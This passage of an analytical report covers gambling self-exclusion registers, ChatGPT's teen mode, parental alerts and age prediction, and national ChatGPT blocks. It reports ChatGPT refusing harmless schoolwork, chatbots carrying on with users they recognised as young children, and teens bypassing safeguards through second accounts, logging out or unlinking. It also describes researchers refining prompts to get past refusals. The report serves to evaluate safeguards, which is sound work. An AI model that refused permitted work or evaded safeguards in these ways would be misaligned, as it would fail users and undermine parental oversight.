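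Tencent later began to request face scans from some accounts that were registered to adults and used late at night. A scan can stop a child who has only a grandparent's login details, but not one whose grandparent is willing to take the scan.

South Korea used a curfew instead of a daily allowance. Its law barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and the system disconnected them at midnight, according to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*. The law took effect in 2011, and the country abandoned it a decade later. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of players' self-reports that suggested the curfew had not reduced playtime.

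Total playtime is a poor test of a curfew, though. A 14-year-old who moves an hour of play from 1 a.m. to 9 p.m. plays as much as before but may sleep longer. Playtime can also fall without any gain in sleep, if a child who cannot play at night stays up with a video or a phone instead. A fair test would measure when children slept as well as how long they played.

### Excluding oneself from one operator or all of them

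Gambling self-exclusion is a control that users opt into. In its simplest form, a gambler asks one casino or website to refuse their custom, but can go to a competitor the same evening. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) cites a review of schemes run by casinos and other venues. Across the studies reviewed, 8% to 59% of self-excluded gamblers had gambled at places they had excluded themselves from, and 12% to 75% had gambled elsewhere.

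A national register applies a single self-exclusion request to every licensed operator it covers. In Sweden, a gambler signs up with an official electronic ID, and licensed sites check the register, called Spelpaus, each time someone logs in. Australia's BetStop matches the details a person gave the register against those they gave a betting company. In *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (2025), Richard Eccles names failed matches as a key way excluded people can still place bets, but he found the extent of the problem unclear.

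The table compares the exclusion registers of Sweden, Britain and Australia. The numbers of people come from the annual report of Sweden's gambling regulator (Spelinspektionen, *Årsredovisning 2025*), the operator of the British register (Gamstop, 2026) and statistics from Australia's communications regulator (ACMA, *BetStop*, 2026).

| Register | What it covers | Length | Ending it early | People excluded |
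|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelpaus (Sweden) | Most licensed gambling, online and in venues | 1, 3 or 6 months, or unlimited | Not possible; an unlimited exclusion can end after 12 months | 134,484 (2025) |
| GAMSTOP (Britain) | Licensed online gambling | 6 months, 1 year or 5 years | Not before the chosen minimum | 614,738 (July 2026) |
| BetStop (Australia) | Licensed online and phone betting | 3 months to a lifetime | After 3 months, with a signed declaration | 40,160 (June 2026) |

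### How many gamble while excluded

Researchers call any gambling during an exclusion a breach. The term covers circumvention, such as using a relative's login on a licensed site, and displacement to unlicensed sites or to gambling the register doesn't cover, such as buying a lottery ticket in a Swedish shop. Other breaches happen because licensed sites don't follow the rules. The Daily Aus' *Online gambling sites found to have breached BetStop rules* reports that six licensed companies broke the Australian rules in 2024, and that some excluded people were able to open accounts or bet as a result.

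Håkansson and Widinghoff surveyed 997 Swedes in May 2020 who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Of the 65 who had used Spelpaus, 25 (38%) said they had gambled while excluded. Nine of those 25 had bought lottery tickets in shops, which the register does not cover. Thirteen had used online casinos, which it covers if they are licensed. Counting only those 13 as breaches gives a stricter rate of 20%.

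In *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (2023), Håkansson and Komzia report a similar survey from 2022, open to anyone who had gambled in the past year. Of those who had used Spelpaus, 49% had gambled while excluded. The increase is weak evidence that the register had become easier to evade, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five, and Spelpaus had existed for two years longer, which gave people more time to lapse.

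In the 2022 survey, 40 of the 65 people who had breached their exclusion said they had used online casinos. That is 62%, not the 82% that Håkansson and Komzia report. Their published percentages fit a total of 49 people. The 40 people are about 30% of everyone in the survey who had used Spelpaus.

The regulator's own survey, Spelinspektionen (2023), covered 607 people who were or had been on the register. It reports that 41% had gambled while excluded, although its figures for separate groups imply at least 46%. Spelinspektionen estimates that about 37% of all respondents had gambled with unlicensed companies. It assumed that excluded people who play at online casinos or bet online are almost certainly using unlicensed sites, but it could not rule out borrowed logins.

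| Survey | Excluded people asked | Share who gambled | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff, Sweden, 2020 | 65 | 38% while excluded; 20% at online casinos | People who gambled online often |
| Håkansson and Komzia, Sweden, 2022 | 135 | 49% while excluded; 30% at online casinos | People who had gambled in the past year |
| Spelinspektionen, Sweden, 2023 | 607 | 41% while excluded; 29% at online casinos or slots | Visitors to helpline, support and official websites, and others |
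| Ipsos, Britain, 2024 | Over 4,600 | 8% on unlicensed sites | GAMSTOP users |

### Why 8% and 67% can both be right

Sweden's two academic surveys recruited only people who had gambled in the past year, so they missed anyone who had excluded themselves and stopped completely. Suppose 1,000 people join a register. Of these, 700 stop gambling for good and 300 later return, including 120 who also gambled while excluded. A survey of current gamblers would find a breach rate of 40%, but the rate among everyone who joined would be 12%.

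The same problem has arisen in Britain. A 2024 evaluation of GAMSTOP by the research company Ipsos found that 8% of GAMSTOP users had gambled on unlicensed sites. In a 2025 newsletter, GAMSTOP contrasted this with a survey of 100 people who used such sites, which found that 67% did so to get around their exclusion. Both figures could be accurate. If 8,000 of 100,000 GAMSTOP users gambled on unlicensed sites, and so did 4,000 people who had never joined the register, GAMSTOP users would make up 67% of the sites' customers.

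The 8% who reported using unlicensed sites may still be too low a figure. SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025) reports that 75% of users in the same evaluation had stopped gambling online, so up to 25% had not. Some of them had probably returned to licensed sites after their exclusion ended. Others may not have known that a site was unlicensed. In *Illegal online gambling*, a report by Britain's Gambling Commission, one woman said she had not thought about licences and just wanted somewhere to gamble.

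People in treatment for gambling problems are an even more selected group. Håkansson and Komzia describe a clinic in southern Sweden where most patients in 2021 had excluded themselves, and most of those had gambled anyway, usually with foreign online companies.

### The pull of unlicensed sites

Most Swedish gambling is with licensed companies, which the exclusion register covers. Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) estimates that these companies took 84% of the money in the competitive part of the market in 2025, compared with 85% a year earlier. An exclusion would therefore block most of what the average gambler uses. But an excluded gambler who wants to continue has a strong reason to look at unlicensed sites, and the regulator has identified 2,186 of them.

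In the same report, 53 people whose most recent gambling had been with an unlicensed company said why they had chosen it. The most common specific reason was a present or past Spelpaus exclusion, given by 13% (about seven people). Another 23% had no particular reason. Excluded people are probably an important group of customers for these sites, but the survey is too small to show how important.

Unlicensed sites also market themselves to excluded gamblers. In the Gambling Commission's focus groups, people who had joined GAMSTOP described emails and social media advertising from sites that promoted themselves as outside the scheme. Some had also received phone calls, which did not always stop when they changed their number. Excluded gamblers may therefore learn of an alternative without searching for one, unlike teenagers who leave one pornography site for another.

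The harm per hour on these sites, *r* in the formula, is probably above 1. One woman in the British research, called Harriet in the report, described sites that removed her mid-game, miscalculated her winnings and made it hard to withdraw money. Licensed sites must refuse her bets and may not market to her. The focus groups were made up of people who had used illegal sites, so they cannot show how common experiences like hers are.

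### Quick to start and slow to end

Many people exclude themselves on impulse. When Spelinspektionen asked people who had just joined Spelpaus how long they had thought about it, 41% said a day or less and 21% said more than six months. Because the exclusion lasts at least a month, even a quick decision continues to protect gamblers when they might have chosen differently later.

Breaches are hard to interpret because the chance of at least one rises with the length of the exclusion. If an excluded gambler has a strong urge to gamble once a fortnight, and one urge in 20 ends on an unlicensed site, the chance of at least one breach is 49% over six months, or 13 urges (1 − 0.95¹³), and 74% over a year. Yet the exclusion prevents gambling in response to 95% of urges in both cases. A survey that measures whether someone has ever gambled while excluded would make the longer exclusion look less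 effective, even if it prevented twice as much gambling.

The delay also changes how people evade the control. Harriet had two months left on her exclusion when she decided she wanted to play slots immediately. She could not cancel it that evening and return to a licensed site, so she searched for an unlicensed one. A compulsory delay therefore sends some people to unlicensed sites when they would otherwise have returned to licensed ones, and it helps overall only if enough others wait until the urge passes. None of these surveys measured how many people wait.

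BetStop, Australia's exclusion register, requires new registrants to stay excluded for at least three months. This minimum doesn't apply to people who have registered before, even though they may need it most. Eccles found that many people register more than once and that repeatedly joining and cancelling can be a sign of harm. He recommends applying the three-month minimum to everyone and asking for stronger evidence before an early cancellation.

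Another weak point is the day the exclusion ends. One person told Spelinspektionen that they had gambled away 1.4 million kronor on the day their exclusion expired. In Australia, Eccles heard of betting companies sending advertisements to people as soon as they left the register. He proposes that returning customers start with a default limit on deposits and bets, and receive no marketing unless they ask for it.

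BetStop also lets people name a supporter, who receives a message when the exclusion is about to end. About one in ten active users have named one. Of those, 70% had chosen a lifetime exclusion, compared with 56% of either all active users or those without a supporter; it is unclear which group the regulator used. People who cancelled early were less likely to have named a supporter. Having a supporter may help people stay excluded, but the people most determined to stop may also be the most willing to tell someone.

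### How much good it does

People who exclude themselves usually report that it helped. In the Ipsos evaluation, almost half of GAMSTOP users had stopped gambling altogether. ACMA's *Self-excluded gamblers reporting a better quality of life* (2025) found that 81% of BetStop registrants had stopped betting on sports or racing and 79% had better mental health.

The Australian results come from a small and probably unusual group. SBC News (2025) reports that 381 of the 12,876 people invited took part, a response rate of 3%. The 81% represents about 309 people, or 2.4% of those invited. People who had gone back to betting may have been less willing to answer a survey about an exclusion that had failed.

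Even if everyone responded, a survey without a comparison group would overstate the benefit. People often join a register after an unusually bad loss, and some would have cut down anyway. They may also have started treatment or handed control of their money to a relative at the same time. Harriet's daughter, for example, helped her join GAMSTOP, and her sister temporarily took over her bank accounts.

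People who breach an exclusion may still benefit from it. Håkansson and Widinghoff describe an earlier study in which scores on a test of gambling problems improved after a period of exclusion, both for people who had breached it and for those who had not, though the first group improved less. This difference may be partly because people with more severe problems had more reason to gamble again.

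Other controls can cover what a register leaves out. TalkBanStop, a British partnership, combines a helpline with GAMSTOP and Gamban, software that blocks gambling sites on a person's devices. Gamban can block unlicensed sites that ignore GAMSTOP, but only on devices where the person has installed it. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that the combination is working, but GamCare runs the helpline, and the evidence on behaviour is self-reported.

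### What a willing user changes

Some people join an exclusion register for reasons other than stopping gambling. In Spelinspektionen's survey, 88% of those who had joined mainly to avoid gambling advertisements had gambled while excluded, compared with 53% of people with signs of a gambling problem. The first group numbered only about 60 people. Most of them had apparently never intended to stop gambling, so their breaches are weak evidence of how well the register works for people who did.

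People willing to join an exclusion register are still hard to reach. In the Gambling Commission's survey of 1,007 people who gamble online, 9% had joined GAMSTOP at some point, as had 38% of those whose scores indicated severe gambling problems. The true uptake is probably higher, because the survey left out anyone who had joined and stopped gambling online. In Australia, only a third of people who had placed a bet in the past year had heard of BetStop.

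China's limits apply to every minor, whether or not the family knows about them, so they do not depend on uptake. Their weakness is instead that children have no reason to cooperate and some adults will lend them an account.

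## Teen safeguards in AI chatbots, and what test accounts found

OpenAI applies teen protections by default to any ChatGPT account it believes belongs to someone aged 13 to 17, and like China's gaming limits, these need nobody's agreement. Parents can add their own controls and receive safety alerts, but this layer is voluntary, like a gambling self-exclusion register, and works only if the teenager agrees to link accounts.

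OpenAI built this system in stages, launching opt-in parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026 and a teen mode, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. Most published tests covered only the earliest stage, so they are a poor guide to what a teenager encounters now.

### Linking a parent's account

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts by email or text message. Nothing changes until the other person accepts. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can have only one linked parent. The parent never sees the teenager's conversations.

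After linking accounts, the parent manages settings that the teenager can see but not change. Most are features that are on by default, such as voice mode, image generation and saved memories, so linking alone doesn't restrict them. Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT at set times, and study hours, which start new chats in a tutoring mode, stay off until someone schedules them.

Safety notifications are on by default, although they may take a few hours to become active. If OpenAI's systems flag a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers decide whether to alert the parent. OpenAI also tells the parent if it permanently closes the teen's account over conversations about violence. The alert names the type of concern but includes no transcript. OpenAI's head of youth and families said the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, as reported in Engadget's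 *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent is notified, loses control of the settings and gets no more alerts. The teenager can also get around the controls without unlinking, by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in, as Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* describes. Because the accounts remain linked, the parent may believe that the controls still cover all of the teenager's use.

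### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

ChatGPT puts anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 at sign-up straight into teen mode. For everyone else, OpenAI predicts age from signals that include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

If the system flags a presumed adult as possibly under 18, it moves the account into teen mode and invites the user to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age estimate. The check is compulsory in some places, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* gives Italy as an example.

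OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. This keeps adults from being repeatedly misclassified as teens, but it also makes a single verification error more serious. A teenager who persuades an older sibling to complete the check could leave teen mode permanently, even if later conversations make it obvious that the user is 15.

The system can also move an account out of teen mode if it decides that the user has turned 18. This ends the link to the parent, along with the settings, alerts and teen protections. The parent and the teenager get about a week's notice, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. If the system is wrong, the teenager loses protection, as with a mistaken face scan, unless they prove their age. The parent cannot do this for them, so correcting the error depends on the person the controls restrict,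 who may not want them.

OpenAI's explanation is that it has to serve both teenagers and adults. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that identifying teenagers lets the company protect them while it continues to "treat adults like adults", and that it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age. The company also cites teenagers' privacy as a reason to limit what parents learn. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledged that people could deliberately bypass OpenAI's guardrails and advised parents to talk to their teenagers about using AI.

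### What no longer depends on parents

The additional content safeguards reduce graphic material, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. At first, they applied only to teenagers who had linked their account to a parent's. Teen mode now includes them whether or not a parent is involved. The table separates the default protections from those that someone must turn on.

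| Protection | What starts it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Teen content safeguards | OpenAI believes the user is 13 to 17 | A linked parent can switch off part of them |
| Safety notifications to a parent | Parent and teenager link accounts | Either, by unlinking; the parent can also opt out |
| Parental limits on voice, images, memory or model training | A linked parent changes the setting | The parent, or the teenager by unlinking |
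| Parental quiet hours and study hours | A linked parent schedules them | The parent, or the teenager by unlinking |

This change probably extended coverage more than any new parental setting could, because it reaches teenagers whose parents have never opened the controls. But alerts still require a linked account. If a 14-year-old whose account isn't linked to a parent's describes a plan for suicide, ChatGPT can suggest a helpline, but OpenAI has no parent's account to notify.

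Campaigners want more of the settings to be automatic. Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objected that teen mode leaves ChatGPT's long-term memory on unless a parent turns it off, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*. Common Sense Media, a US charity that rates media and technology for families, had advised parents to leave memory on. It reasoned that memory might help ChatGPT detect distress that builds over several conversations, although it can also deepen a teenager's attachment to the chatbot.

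OpenAI promised teen defaults for people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It did so in its Teen Safety Blueprint, a policy document that predates age prediction. No published test shows whether logged-out users get these defaults. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI says it places people in teen mode if they say they are teenagers or its system estimates that they are under 18. Logged-out users have given no age and have no account history from which to estimate one, and OpenAI's help pages describe age prediction only for accounts.

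A simple test would be to send the same sensitive requests from a teen account, an adult account and a logged-out browser. If the logged-out answers matched the adult ones, any teenager could leave teen mode by logging out. Even if they matched the teen ones, logging out would still bypass parental alerts and quiet hours.

### Other chatbots

Google gives parents of younger children more control over access than OpenAI gives parents of teenagers. A child under 13 can use Gemini, Google's chatbot, only through a supervised account and with a parent's consent. Common Sense Media still rated that version high risk (*Youth AI Safety Institute*). For teenagers, Google has moved towards identifying them automatically. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* describes US tests of a model that estimates a user's age from search history, YouTube viewing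 and the age of the account.

Anthropic limited its chatbot, Claude, to adults in 2025, so a teenager who used it had no teen mode and no account a parent could link to. Meta bars under-13s from Meta AI but admits teenagers. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered the company to overhaul its teen safeguards on Facebook and Instagram, including protections involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

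Companion apps, whose chatbots are designed to act as friends or partners, have had weaker barriers. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that testers could easily get around both the apps' age gates and the teen guardrails on Character.AI, one of the best-known services (*New report finds AI companion chatbots 'failing the most basic tests'*). Character.AI has since announced its own age estimation.

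### Tests from before age prediction

In October 2025, Common Sense Media reported that in early tests of ChatGPT's parental controls, warnings about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to reach the parent. In another test that November, some warnings took over 48 hours and others never came.

Lyonne Zhu of the Family Online Safety Institute, a US non-profit, ran tests with a simulated teen account in the same month. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, Zhu identified weaknesses in age assurance, delays before controls took effect, purchases made within a chat and exposure to risky content. A single simulated account can show that a failure happens but not how often. Teen mode may have fixed some of these problems, although OpenAI still warns that a parent's changes may not take effect immediately and may apply only to new conversations.

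Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested which subjects triggered an alert to parents. They had an AI model write messages in a child's voice on seven kinds of risk, then refine each message up to 15 times to get past refusals. People typed the final messages into a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Messages about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered an alert, but messages about fraud, hate speech, malware and invasions of privacy never did.

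The missing alerts are weak evidence about whether the system worked as designed, because OpenAI had promised alerts about possible self-harm, not about fraud or malware. ChatGPT also often refused harmless schoolwork, such as questions about anatomy or how to avoid being hacked, which is more troubling for families. These refusals give even teenagers with no interest in forbidden material a reason to use another account. Ersoz and colleagues did not check whether their AI-written messages resembled real children's writing, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

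### Chatbots that guessed a child's age and carried on

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a larger audit, tested whether chatbots respond when a user is plainly a child. It covered 1,050 chat sessions with ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. In 720 of them, the scripted user was a child of 5, 7, 9 or 11. The companies' policies barred children that young, except that Google allowed them on supervised accounts.

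Some messages revealed the child's age through a birthday or school year, while others only hinted at it through homework questions or favourite television shows. After each message, the script prompted the chatbot to guess the user's age. The script ended with a neutral request, for a short poem about dogs, to test whether the chatbot had blocked the child.

| What the chatbot had to go on | Guesses that put the child under 13 |
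|---|---|
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints in the same chat | 42% |
| A direct statement, in a short chat | 93% |
| A direct statement, after the hints | 99% |

No chatbot blocked a child in any of the 720 sessions. In two, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult but did not mention parental consent.

The researchers describe this as "willful ignorance", partly because some chatbots switched to childish language while declining to guess that the user was a child. A more innocent explanation is that the language model that writes the replies may be separate from the system that controls access, and a model can adapt its tone without being instructed to report signs that the user is a child. In either case, the child can keep using the chatbot. To show that a company could connect the two, the researchers instructed a version of Gemini to end the chat once it was confident that the user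 was under 13. It did so in 59 of 60 short sessions in which the child's age was stated.

The chatbots identified younger children from hints much more reliably than older ones. After six hints, they recognized 67% of the 5-year-olds as under 13, but only 7% of the 11-year-olds. An 11-year-old's homework and viewing habits overlap with a 13-year-old's, and a 17-year-old's overlap with an adult's. A model that acted on weak hints would therefore misclassify many people close to the age limit.

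The audit did not test ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI announced on 20 January 2026, around the time data collection ended. OpenAI designed the system to tell adults from under-18s using account history, and the audit used fresh, logged-out sessions, which have no account history.

### Adult accounts that never switched

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran the first substantial test of age prediction. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts between July and September, about half before teen mode launched and half after. The stated age was 13 to 17 on most of the accounts and 19 on several.

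Testers used those adult accounts to pose as young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about middle-school homework, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved an account into teen mode or asked for proof of age. The earlier audit had found the same gap between what a chatbot can detect and what the service does.

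A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on account age and patterns of use. Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, replies in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that seven days is a long time for a child to go without protection. Both points can be true, since a system that needs a month would eventually identify a regular user, but a teenager could avoid detection by opening a new account every few weeks. The testers were also adults, and at least one account was a paid one, which a real 13-year-old is less likely to have.

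### Alerts that did not arrive

The institute also created more than a dozen teen accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers then discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in explicit terms for five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

OpenAI responded that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and later added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. If only six had been linked long enough and the system caught half of such conversations, it would miss all six less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶). The delay therefore explains some of the missing alerts but probably not all of them.

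In its longer tests, the institute received four alerts. Two came before teen mode launched, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject, which suggests that OpenAI had become faster. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) presents the later two as a rate of two in 450 prompts, which exaggerates the failure. All 450 came from one account, many were not about a crisis, and a parent does not need a separate alert for each message. A better measure would be the share of teenagers in crisis whose parents heard about it in time, but measuring that requires many accounts.

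The institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. The results fit that conclusion, but the new accounts were also free, while the ones that produced alerts were paid, and human reviewers may have judged the cases differently. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

### What teen mode changed

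After teen mode launched, ChatGPT's answers worsened on one measure and improved on another. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so teen mode may not have caused these differences.

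ChatGPT refused requests for sexual roleplay in both rounds, but it sometimes answered as a romantic partner when a tester began talking to it as one. A teenager who gets such a reply has bypassed the safeguard unintentionally and may not know it exists.

The time controls were easier to get around. Quiet hours shut the app as promised, but a teenager could get around them by changing a device setting. Study hours only make chats start in tutoring mode, which a teenager can turn off in seconds. Once the mode was off, ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI's help page accurately describes study hours as a default, so turning the mode off is hardly circumvention, but a parent who set them may have expected a stricter control.

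The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep minors off it for now. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses funding from companies whose products the institute evaluates, and Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on the original parental controls. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the conclusions.

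### Errors in both directions

OpenAI has not published how often its age prediction mistakes teenagers for adults or adults for teenagers. The only figure for teenagers mistaken for adults comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the system classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, when about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million were getting the adult version.

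The 12% miss rate may be much higher among teenagers who lie about their age. If 70% of teenage users give their real age and are put in teen mode automatically, and the 12% is a share of all teenage users, then all the errors would fall on the other 30%, and the system would miss 40% of that group (0.12 ÷ 0.3). But if the report's figure comes from a test on accounts with no stated age, 12% would be the right rate for teenagers who lie.

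The institute's results fit a miss rate of 40% better than one of 12%. If the system missed 12% of under-age accounts, it would miss three in a row about once in 580 attempts, compared with about once in 16 at 40%. Both estimates are rough because similar accounts run by the same testers are likely to succeed or fail together, and the 12% may describe accounts with a longer history.

Evidence on the opposite error, classifying adults as teenagers, consists of complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in teen mode and resent having to provide a selfie or an ID to get out. Even a low error rate would affect many people, because most users are adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in April 2026. If 100 million were under 18, each percentage point of error among the rest would put 8 million adults in teen mode.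 A 5% error rate would put 40 million adults there, compared with 88 million teenagers correctly placed there if the system missed 12% of them.

OpenAI can catch more teenagers by acting on weaker evidence, but more adults will then face an ID check, which many people refuse to complete. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to let some teenagers go undetected. It promises to choose the safer setting when it is unsure of a user's age, but it decides how much doubt counts as being unsure. OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether its system could meet Ofcom's standard for age inference on social media.

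### What OpenAI has not disclosed

On the day teen mode launched, Common Sense Media's institute published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky. They wrote that evidence was still missing on how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one.

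The institute's own tests have since provided partial answers about false ages and alerts. OpenAI has begun publishing evaluations of how its models respond to under-18s on sensitive subjects. These evaluations could show whether teen mode responds well, but not how many teenagers are in it.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts. OpenAI's staff told European online-safety organisations in April 2026 that they had seen "good engagement from families", according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), but the notes give no figure. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find.

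The low uptake of other parental controls supports Golin's view. Account linking on ChatGPT may be even less common, because the teenager also has to agree. Teenagers who agree may be closer to their parents than those who refuse. If so, the alerts would miss many teenagers who have nobody at home to confide in.

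## AI access limits in natural experiments and case reports

Test accounts show how a chatbot treats someone posing as a teenager, but not how real users react when they lose access. Some evidence of those reactions comes from limits on real users' access. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, OpenAI does not offer it in China, and Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. The Italian and Chinese evidence mainly concerns adults who wanted ChatGPT for work.

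### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced the block on 31 March 2023, and it took effect the next day. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, who kept their access. Their preferred measure was the release, a version of a program ready for others to download. In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to make a release than the comparison predicted. The gap then disappeared.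 They concluded that programmers had lost time finding a way around the block and then carried on as before.

The 50% drop amounts to about a dozen fewer people making a release each day, because only about 960 of the Italian programmers listed an organisation and roughly 2.4% of such users made a release on a typical day. The study tested releases and three other measures separately on programmers who did and didn't list an organisation, and the other seven comparisons showed no significant change. If the block had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about a third of the time.

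The same economists replaced this draft a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and reached a different result.

| | 2023 draft | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Overall output | Releases halved for two days in one group; other measures unchanged | No significant change |
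| Less experienced programmers | Not the focus | About 10% more likely to produce something for two days |

In the newer version, Kreitmeir and Raschky also find that project owners accepted more of the changes that less experienced programmers proposed after the block began. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these programmers faulty code or distracting them. If all of these programmers had got around the block at once, their work should not have changed, so some of them probably lost access for a day or two.

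The steady output of experienced programmers is harder to interpret. They may have circumvented the block, switched to another tool or never relied on ChatGPT much. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, still worked in Italy. Many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, which would have limited circumvention during working hours.

Search data give more direct evidence that people looked for a way around the block. On 3 April, the first working day, searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than expected on Google's index. They averaged 21 points higher over the week, and the effect faded within days. As in the American studies, the index measures relative interest rather than numbers of users. Nearly 10% more people than expected also reached the Tor network through its unlisted entry points that week, although ordinary Tor connections barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no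 daily figures for VPN use, so the share of Italian ChatGPT users who got around the block remains unknown.

### ChatGPT in countries where it is unavailable

When a block lasts for years, people have more time to get around it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific papers from countries where OpenAI did not offer it, including China, Russia and Iran. In the early months, users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account.

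The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from wording. Early versions of the chatbot overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the software on preprints, which are papers that scientists post before formal publication.

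By August 2023 the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with access. False alarms cannot explain a gap that large, because the software wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers written before ChatGPT's release, with similar rates in both groups of countries. The gap also appeared before the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public at the end of August.

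Bao and colleagues found that many scientists kept using ChatGPT or something very like it, and concluded that the restrictions were ineffective in science. But the restrictions could have greatly reduced use even though it remained high. If 40% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT had it been freely available, a rate of 22% would mean that the restrictions prevented almost half of the use, even though that rate was twice as high as elsewhere.

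The researchers tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, since scientists there should have similar reasons to want help with English. Use was again no lower in the restricted countries, which makes a large hidden effect less likely. However, more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours, and Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more for reasons unrelated to English.

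The data are also weakest for the first ten weeks, when the software was most likely to be detecting ChatGPT itself because ChatGPT had no major competitor. Use did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries in that period. But the software flagged only about 3% of biomedical preprints, including false alarms, and the estimated difference had a margin of error of almost two percentage points. The restrictions could therefore have halved early use without the study detecting it.

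Other weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. The researchers' ChatGPT prompts may not resemble the ones scientists used. Scientists with legal access may have relied on ChatGPT more for tasks other than polishing abstracts, which would make their use look lower than it was. Scientists under pressure to publish in English may also try harder than most people to get around a restriction.

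Bao and colleagues describe a market that emerged to sell accounts and intermediary services to people in restricted countries. With such a market, circumvention depends less on technical skill than on money and trust in the seller. In July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to block users in unsupported places after it kept detecting traffic from China. The study cannot show whether the tighter block worked, because its data end four months earlier and its software detects wording typical of early versions of ChatGPT. By then, Chinese users also had legal chatbots available, so the tighter block may have led more of them to switch than to stop using chatbots.

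### A banned user with a second account

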